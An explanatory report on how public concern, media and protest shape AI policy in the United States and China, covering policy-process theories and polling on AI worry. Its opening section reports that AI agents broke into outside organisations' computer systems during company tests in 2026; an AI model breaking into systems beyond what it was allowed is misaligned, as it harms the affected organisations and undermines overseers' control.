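# How public opinion, the media and protest shape AI policy in the United States and China

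## What has to happen before public concern changes AI policy?

AI policy is the laws, regulations and official orders that governments use to promote or limit artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China have the largest AI industries, so their governments' decisions have effects well beyond their borders. Surveys in both countries measure public concern, meaning the share of people who say that a risk worries them. These risks include lost jobs, faked videos and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Political scientists call the degree to which policy changes because public opinion changed "responsiveness". It is hard to show that public opinion caused a policy change, because governments also listen to scientists, companies and generals, and may adopt a rule the public wants for unrelated reasons.

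In the United States, a federal AI law needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The president can also act alone through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and which a successor can withdraw. States can write their own AI laws unless the federal government pre-empts them with a law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. In China, the Communist Party sets the direction. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, had raised issues with the Party's Central Committee, drafted rules once the Committee approved, and then brought in ministries such as those for industry and public security to co-sign them. Above the ministries sit the State Council, roughly a cabinet, and the National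 People's Congress, the legislature that would have to pass any general AI law.

The United States and China both had something new to react to in the summer of 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. An agent is a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Both companies paused some of their training, and in September their chief executives called for slower development.

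### From worry to an enforced rule

Public concern has to pass through several steps before it leads to a binding rule. First, the issue must gain salience, which is how much it weighs with people against other issues, for instance when they vote. It must then enter the policy agenda, the short list of problems that officials are actively working on. Officials must then make a decision, and somebody must enforce it. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of the research, treats agenda, adoption and implementation as distinct phases because an issue can get through one and fail at the next. There are examples of AI issues failing at every step.

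Voters can worry about AI without giving it much weight when they vote. In the American congressional elections of 2026, two rival groups formed to influence AI policy, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races. They spent it through affiliated super PACs, political funds that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. Curi (2026) reported on election day, in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Groups that buy this much advertising have a strong reason to find out what sways voters, so their choice suggests that other subjects swayed voters more. This evidence is indirect, because a group with an unpopular position on AI would also avoid the subject. A smaller group that favours regulation, Guardrails Alliance, did attack candidates over AI.

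Public attention to an issue can also fail to put it on policymakers' agenda. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, about 4.9 million from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress. Members of Congress tweeted more about AI after the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic promise, but not after the public tweeted more about its ethics. Twitter users are not representative of the electorate, and the data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the result is more a warning that this can happen than a description of the present.

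An issue can then stay on the agenda without becoming law. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced plans to regulate AI and called China's rules a "wake up call to the nation", as quoted by Sheehan. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law. Enforcement can also be difficult. China's rules require companies to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. At the first meetings about these filings, according to reports that Sheehan cites, officials understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors. An agency with so little technical understanding depends on companies to tell it whether they comply.

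### Why attention rises, fades and sometimes bites

Public concern about a problem can rise and fall while the problem itself stays much the same. Writing about pollution soon after the first Earth Day, the economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public perception of most American "crises" follows a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom" more than it follows real conditions. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. In the first, a problem alarms some experts but the public has not noticed it. In the second, the public becomes alarmed and is enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. People then realise how much real progress would require, their interest declines, and the issue enters a limbo in which interest occasionally revives.

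Governments do act during the issue-attention cycle, even though public concern eventually fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the activity of government organisations and found that activity peaked with concern or just after it. If AI follows the same pattern, the period around a peak of alarm matters far more for policy than the quiet years before and after it.

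What officials do in that period depends on which proposals are already available. John Kingdon, a political scientist, proposed in 1984 that three streams run through government more or less independently: problems that people want solved, policy proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when the streams meet. They are often brought together by a crisis, a change of government or a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has promoted a proposal for years while waiting for a problem to attach it to. On this account, public fear doesn't change policy unless a workable proposal is available. Politicians also respond to the national mood as they perceive it, which can differ from what a survey would show.

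Kingdon set out to explain how issues reach the agenda, and critics complained that he didn't explain how policies are then adopted. Signé describes a 2015 revision by Herweg and colleagues that divides Kingdon's policy window into two. The first is an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a proposal. The second is a decision window, when vetoes, party discipline and the number of seats each party holds determine whether the proposal is adopted. Schumer's effort got through an agenda window but never reached a decision window.

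Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why most policy barely changes for decades and then changes abruptly. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, starts from the scarcity of attention. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how small communities of specialists handle thousands of issues, adjusting policy in small steps, out of public view. Where one interest dominates such a community, it holds a "policy monopoly", which a favourable public image protects. American civilian nuclear power had one for as long as people associated it with progress and expertise. Opponents then linked it to danger and environmental damage, outsiders felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, but when they take one up, small causes can have large effects. The institutions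 they create also tend to outlast the excitement, which makes this account considerably less pessimistic than Downs's.

In a study in the same collection, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared what Americans named in Gallup polls as the country's most important problem with many kinds of government output. They ranked these outputs by "institutional friction", the difficulty of getting anything through, and found that public priorities showed up most where friction was low. Holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law, so a burst of hearings on AI is weak evidence that a law will follow. Campaigns in the United States can also turn to more than one level of government, and one that fails in Congress may succeed with a state government.

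A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and official attention to a risk at the same time. Kingdon coined the term but defined it loosely. Thomas Birkland made the definition more precise, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out his criteria. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or point to greater harm to come, the harm must fall on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at practically the same moment. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which will have an effect, and many have none. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, since both sides flood the debate with their own account of the problem. A single event generally tends to have less effect than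 an accumulation of them. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that much depends on which organised groups are already active, because they try to widen the issue after an event or to contain it.

The AI break-ins of 2026 only partly fit these criteria. They were sudden and unusual, and they suggested that worse could happen. But they directly harmed only a handful of organisations, and the companies disclosed some of them months later, so there was no single moment of shared alarm. Slower harms, such as job losses, fit even less well. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19, which filled the agenda of Congress, did not meet the classic definition, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it.

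### The public as a thermostat

Success can also lower the pressure. In the thermostatic model of Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, what people tell pollsters when asked whether they want more of a policy is a relative preference, *R*. It equals the level of policy they would like, *P\**, minus the level they believe they have, *P*. From one year to the next, then,

Δ*R* = Δ*P\** − Δ*P*.

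Suppose the public's preferred level of AI regulation is 70 on an invented scale from 0 to 100, and the current law is at 30. Demand for more regulation is the difference, 40. If Congress passes an act that raises the law to 60, demand drops to 10, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. If an accident then raises the preferred level to 90, demand rises to 30.

Wlezien tested the idea on American attitudes to spending on defence and on five social programmes. Surveys had asked since 1973 whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount, and he calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share. Net support fell when appropriations rose and recovered when they dropped. For defence, he also had to allow for changes in how much spending people wanted, so he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for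 the threat they felt.

The model implies that demand for AI regulation should fall once regulation arrives, and that this fall would not mean the earlier worry was shallow. The public Wlezien studied reacted to spending decisions, and in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he and Stuart Soroka said that news coverage gives people a good signal of where policy is heading. Demand for AI regulation could therefore fall when voters read that a law has passed, before anyone enforces it.

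It is uncertain whether public opinion on AI follows this thermostatic pattern. Wlezien expected the effect only where policy is clearly defined and salient, and AI rules offer nothing as easy to follow as a defence budget. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply the thermostatic model only to issues that divide the parties, and use other models for nonpartisan issues and long cultural shifts. AI does not yet clearly belong to any of these groups.

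### When can opinion take the credit?

There is a respectable case that public opinion affects policy in the United States as a whole. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found considerable agreement, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They judged that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but warned against concluding that policy is responsive everywhere. A later study by Barberá and colleagues, which Schiff cites, covered 100 topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. These findings are averages across many issues, so they cannot settle whether opinion changes policy on a particular one.

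To credit public opinion with a particular decision, one would want evidence that opinion moved first, that the officials who decided knew it had moved, and that no other cause explains the decision as well. Even the order of events can be hard to establish. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say nobody can tell whether the coverage, the worry or the hearings were the primary cause, although the episode looks like a textbook case of government responding to public opinion. Schiff used a statistical method designed to find out who moved first, but he warns readers not to treat his result as strict proof of causation.

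There is often evidence that officials knew about public concern, such as a poll in a briefing paper or a minister's reference to complaints. Ruling out other causes of a policy change takes more work, and for AI there are at least four.

- Expert advice can move officials without any public pressure. In an experiment with American state legislators, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, found that expert information about AI raised engagement by 28 percent over a control group, and that stories raised it by 34 percent.
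- Companies lobby, pay for research and promote the problems they would prefer governments to work on.
- An incident can act on officials directly. A senator who reads a security briefing about a break-in does not need a poll to be alarmed. By Birkland's definition a focusing event reaches officials and the public together, which means that the order of events will not separate the two explanations in exactly the cases where people most want to know.
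- Rivalry abroad can push towards rules or away from them, and Schumer's remark about China is an instance of the first.

A rule's content is often better evidence of what caused it than its date is. Sheehan traces China's 2021 regulation of recommendation algorithms to the Party's fear of losing control over the news people see, but traces the regulation's protections for delivery workers to a public outcry over their conditions.

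Leaders can also shape the opinion they then appear to follow. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) reports an experiment in which state legislators sent constituents letters whose content was varied at random. Some letters stated a position that the recipient had opposed in an earlier survey. Recipients moved towards their legislator's view, often even when the letter gave hardly any reasons. Such a letter is an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader, party or expert that people use to form a view on an unfamiliar issue, and few issues are as unfamiliar as the behaviour of frontier AI. If a company head warns of danger, public worry rises and a government then cites that worry, the pressure for policy may not have started with the public. The problem is sharper in China, where the party-state steers what media and platforms say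 and how they say it, a practice called public-opinion guidance. Officials may have already decided to allow the online anger that appears before a new rule.

### Counting the delay

The response lag measures speed as the time from the event that aroused the public to the first binding rule. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, a lag of about seventeen months. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress, but those years of deadlock count as part of the earlier wait between expert warning and event.

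The two periods have different causes. The wait depends partly on luck, since a dangerous technology may go years without a visible accident, while the lag depends mostly on institutions and how hard people push them. Adding the two together would make a government look slow because nothing had yet gone wrong. Warnings about loss of control go back decades before the break-ins of 2026, so the wait for AI was long, whatever the lag turns out to be. Voluntary pledges do not end the lag, because they bind nobody. For harms that build up gradually, without a datable event, the lag has no obvious starting point.

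## How worried are Americans about AI?

Most Americans say AI worries them, and that share has hardly changed since 2023 on the longest-running measure. The share who want the president and Congress to make AI a priority has grown quickly during 2026, but from a very low level.

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September, in which 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*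 (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 40% were more anxious than hopeful and 27% were more hopeful. Navigator leans Democratic, but its finding that 66% want more regulation is close to other pollsters' results.

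ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October and found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked a side, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Opinion probably didn't shift that much in the three weeks between the polls. When Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered 1,320 adults a middle answer in June and July, 35% expected AI's good and bad effects on the country to balance out, and 39% expected a negative impact. Many Americans have mixed feelings about AI, and they seem to lean negative when they have to choose.

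### How many fear for human survival?

Poll results vary even more on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that it might. In early October, 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future. Days later, 33% in the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

Because the three polls asked different questions, a voter who sees a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity would probably count as alarmed in two of them but not the third. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A 5% chance of extinction is enough to feel somewhat concerned about, so she would be among the 73%. Reuters/Ipsos asked about what could happen, and she thinks it could, so she would be among the 62%. ABC asked about the size of the risk, and she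 would probably not call 5% high, so she would not be among the 33%.

Smaller details of the wording also matter. "Could potentially threaten" hedges twice, which makes the statement easy to agree with. The Reuters/Ipsos wording combines the idea that AI could escape control with the idea that this would put humanity's future at risk, and someone who is sure of the first may accept the second too. The Reuters/Ipsos figure also covers registered voters, while the other two cover all adults.

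A single question can produce the same spread, depending on which answers are counted. On 13–15 September, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico using a graded scale. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Counting only the first group gives 17%, adding the second gives 37%, and adding the third gives 63%. The 37% is close to ABC's 33% and to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were "very" concerned, while the 63% is close to the 62% from Reuters/Ipsos.

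So the three polls are compatible. Most Americans don't expect AI to cause human extinction, but roughly a third regard it as a serious danger to human survival. Perhaps another third wouldn't go that far, but accept that extinction is possible and are uneasy about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% said they were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all".

### Has worry grown?

Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked opinion since 2021 by repeatedly asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, though the 2021 wording was slightly different. The age figures below come from Pew's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026). All columns but the last show the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

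| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | More excited (all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 18 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 15 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 10 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 11 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 10 |
| Jun 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 9 |

Worry rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off overall. But it has risen 16 points among adults under 30 since 2024 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 since 2023.

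Other polls show more change. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026. The share was about the same in September. Fox News reported in late 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change of that size could be due to chance in a sample of 1,277.

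The polls may disagree partly because Fox's question could register a change from worried to very worried, while Pew's can't. Worry may therefore have become more intense even though Pew's results stayed flat. Views on the pace of AI show little sign of a jump after the July break-ins, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) already had 63% saying "too quickly" in February.

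### Who worries most?

From 2021 onwards, Pew found Republicans slightly more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the parties were level, with about half of each more concerned than excited. By the autumn of 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

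The gap between the parties depends largely on the subject. In Annenberg's survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, a gap of only 5 points. On the environment, the gap was 21 points. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, while majorities of both saw a high risk of hacking. The widest gaps are on issues that divided the parties long before AI, which suggests that many people are extending existing disagreements to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that views did not closely follow party or age.

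Which age group is most worried depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, the over-65s were still the most concerned group. But in the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over, and in Annenberg's survey, 47% of under-30s and 30% of over-65s expected a negative impact on the country. Older people seem unenthusiastic about AI in daily life (only 4% told Pew they were more excited than concerned) but not especially gloomy about its effect on the country. Among under-30s, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026).

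People who use AI a lot are less worried about it in general. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid using it. But heavy users and non-users were almost equally likely to expect AI to be bad for jobs (57% and 58%) and for privacy (69% and 68%).

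### What do people worry about?

No single poll ranks every worry. On the ABC list, the hacking of secure computer systems was most often called a high risk (73%). Others included the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and greater inequality (54%), while extinction came last (33%). Annenberg asked instead whether AI's impact on various parts of life would be positive or negative. Most people expected a negative impact on privacy and data security (69%), children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). Fewer (38%) expected a negative impact on household utility costs in a survey wave from February and March, and 26% weren't sure.

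Energy bills matter more to Americans when they are asked about a particular data centre. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% cited electricity costs as a reason.

It is hard to tell how loss of control ranks among Americans' worries about AI, because pollsters rarely list it separately. Navigator grouped cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity in one answer. 44% chose it as one of their top two concerns, but the poll doesn't show how many of them had scams in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. People who fear misuse more may still want AI kept under control. The Los Angeles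 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

Many of these worries are about the country more than about people's own lives. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States. In Annenberg's February and March polling, 29% were worried about losing their own work or hours to AI. The people asked included retirees and others without a job. Among people aged 30 to 49, the figure was 44%. In the ABC poll, half of adults said AI was good for them personally.

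### How much does it weigh against other issues?

Voters can fear AI and still want politicians to deal with other issues first. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

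It is harsh to conclude that these voters don't care. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for them until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may have been thinking of a distant century, or may doubt that a vote could change the outcome. Some of the 27% may also not believe it in the way they believe that rent is due. Saying "likely" to a pollster requires no trade-off, whereas naming AI as a top issue means leaving out something else, such as prices or healthcare. The issues people name are therefore a better guide to what voters will reward than whether they say "likely".

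More Americans nevertheless now see AI as a priority. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested that year. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but well behind inflation and living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%).

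An issue can make someone's top five more easily than the top two The Argument asked for, so the results aren't comparable. Lists also remind people that AI is an issue. In an open-ended question, such as Gallup's on the country's most important problem, respondents must think of AI themselves and usually name only one or two problems, so AI would almost certainly score lower than Navigator's 21%. Some people who worry about AI because of jobs might also answer "the economy" and not be counted as naming AI.

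### Whom do people trust to handle it?

Worried voters have no obvious party to turn to. In October, 26% of respondents to the ABC poll said they trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. AP-NORC's figures in September were 23%, 21% and 39%. Nearly 2 in 10 of its respondents said they trusted both parties equally, which may account for some of the difference. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither was.

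Public distrust extends beyond the parties to AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Navigator let people pick three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were the top choice, picked by 48%, compared with 33% for a new federal agency and 21% for AI companies.

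## What do people in China think of AI, and can the surveys be trusted?

In the main international surveys, people in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. But when pollsters in China ask about work, large majorities often say they are worried. Hardly anyone has asked about loss of control, and none of these surveys represents the whole country.

The best-known figures come from Ipsos, a polling company that has run a yearly survey on AI since 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the 2025 round, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data separately and may not have published it, which makes it harder to check. Malay Mail (2026) reports the next round, for which Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults online in 32 countries. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*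 (2025) is an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, run with the University of Melbourne. Edelman, a public relations firm, has compared trust in AI. The first, third and fourth rows of the table come from an essay by Zilan Qian in the magazine Asterisk.

| Survey | What people said | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | over 85 | under 45 |
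| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products and services make me excited | 83 | 33 |
| KPMG and Melbourne | Willing to trust AI output and share information with it at work | 73 | 52 |
| KPMG and Melbourne | Intentionally use AI at work | 88 | 48 |
| Edelman | Trust AI | 87 | 32 |

The gaps are too wide to be due to chance. But none of the five questions covers people's fears, and someone can use an AI product, trust its output and still worry about AI's future effects.

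### How worried are people about work?

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes two Chinese surveys from 2025. Tencent Research Institute, part of the technology company Tencent, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September. Nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger people reported more anxiety about their occupation. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that 71.59% of its young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only the cost of housing and living ranked higher. But that answer combines two worries, and a graduate who can't find a good job might choose it without thinking about AI.

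A 2025 survey by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business (CKGSB) in Beijing found an even higher figure. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) reports that 85.5% of respondents said they might be unemployed within three years because of AI. According to CKGSB's *The Impact of AI on Employee Mental Health in China*, the respondents were 11,814 science and technology workers, whom the school reached through an online survey platform for tech professionals. They are probably more exposed to AI than most workers, and people can agree that they "might" lose their jobs without thinking it likely.

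The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, surveyed 4,000 urban internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares the results. On a scale of 0 to 100, average agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points, while agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. Average agreement with "I worry AI may replace my job" was about 45, which does not mean that 45% of people were worried.

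ChinaTalk also cites search data as a sign of growing "AI anxiety". People search for a phrase out of curiosity as well as anxiety, so the data show that the subject has become more prominent but not how many people are worried.

Other surveys found little worry. In a University College London survey from 2026, fewer than 10% feared job losses. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported on a poll of nearly 3,500 young people by the research arm of Soul, a Chinese social app. The respondents were overwhelmingly positive about generative AI and mostly interested in how to make money from it.

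### How can people be optimistic and anxious?

People can sincerely believe that AI is good for the economy and bad for their own careers. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 77% of respondents in China expected more use of AI to improve the economy. A translator in Shanghai who finishes her work faster with AI might be one of them, and would agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but she could also tell Tencent that AI is devaluing her skills.

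Citigroup, the investment bank, found that most of its Chinese respondents believed AI would replace many jobs, but respondents as a whole were more divided about their own job security. A majority thought AI could improve their earnings.

None of this fully reconciles the business school's 85.5% with University College London's figure of under 10%. A software engineer who expects to find another job may think she could lose hers without fearing it, but it is hard to believe that three-quarters of respondents feel that way. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how many Chinese people fear for their jobs.

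Online samples can also be unrepresentative. Ipsos warned that its samples in Malaysia and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and Stanford HAI says that the KPMG survey may over-represent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In China this could exaggerate both optimism and worry about jobs, because young office workers use AI a lot and do the kind of work it can most easily take over. Farmers and builders have less reason to feel strongly about AI either way, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States.

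But the skew probably doesn't explain the gap between the two countries. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the KPMG survey remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

Yang and Zhang found that younger people in China worried somewhat more about AI taking their jobs, while people over 35 worried more about failing to keep up with technology. A sample with too many young people would therefore overstate worry about jobs and understate worry about keeping up.

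### Why is optimism so high?

One explanation is that decades of new technology in China came with rising incomes, which made people hopeful about the next technology. Qian describes people who went straight from cash to mobile payments without ever holding a bank card, and a high-speed rail network that grew from nothing in 2003 to 50,000 km in 2025. If this explanation is right, people in other fast-developing countries should be optimistic too, and in Ipsos's 2026 survey most people in India, Indonesia and Thailand also thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), a survey of 37 countries, found that people in richer countries tended to worry more about jobs, partly because people in middle-income countries were often unsure.

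Rising incomes do less to explain recent changes, since optimism fell between the Academy's two surveys. In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) attributes the difference to their economic outlooks and job prospects. But Qian puts youth unemployment in China at close to 17%, a rate that gives young people there little reason to feel secure.

Official messaging may also help explain Chinese optimism about AI. The State Council published an "AI+" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society, and state media promote the technology. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, cites an unnamed survey in which 69% saw more benefit than risk. The article suggests everyday benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change as reasons, but doesn't mention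 Xinhua's own coverage.

Some evidence supports the idea that people worry less about AI when they think someone competent is managing its risks. In the KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards were sufficient, although 63% also said AI regulation was required. In the Ipsos survey, only 31% of US respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

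But people in China don't simply repeat what officials tell them. Yang and Zhang found that agreement that China was in the world's top tier in AI fell from about 70 points in 2019 to 60 in 2023, although officials expressed pride in Chinese technology. In 2026, thousands of people queued outside technology companies' offices to have OpenClaw, an AI agent, installed on their devices while the state was warning about its security.

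Qian thinks much of what looks like enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. In the late 1990s the government restructured state-owned companies, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. Many had relied on their employers for housing, medical care and pensions. Government help was often too small or never arrived. Meanwhile, other people were getting rich, and many came to blame the unemployed for failing to adapt.

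The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people believe that change can't be stopped and that they must get on board before their chance disappears. People felt this way about learning English around 2000 and learning to code in the 2010s. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who takes a course because she fears becoming obsolete may well tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and that she accepts it. Qian complains that the usual survey questions don't distinguish this person from someone who is delighted by AI. Qian cites figures of 95% for willingness to accept AI and 49% for the belief that it will replace jobs.

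If she is right, people who fear AI more should also use it more. Citigroup found some evidence of this: heavy users were the most inclined to believe both that AI would replace jobs and that it could raise earnings. The Academy's surveys fit less well, because people over 35 and those without a degree were more anxious about falling behind but less active in learning about AI than younger people and graduates.

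The last-bus argument also draws on a particular Chinese history, so it can't explain why Indonesians and Thais are optimistic too. It may describe what Chinese optimism feels like better than it explains why it is so common. Pollsters could test it by asking people whether they would still use AI if their colleagues and competitors did not.

### Do people hide their real views?

Some respondents may also state views they do not hold because their real ones seem risky to share. This is called preference falsification, and it can happen in public as well as in polls. Researchers can estimate how common it is with a list experiment.

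List experiments divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees, say, three harmless statements and reports how many it agrees with, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1. The difference, 0.6, implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed an opinion on it. If 90% agree when asked directly, direct questions overstate support by about 30 percentage points.

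*Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used four list experiments in an online survey in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 24.5 to 26.5 points. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Researchers disagree about the reason. *Who Is Afraid of the Chinese State?* (Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang, 2018) questioned whether political fear explains why people overreport their trust in government.

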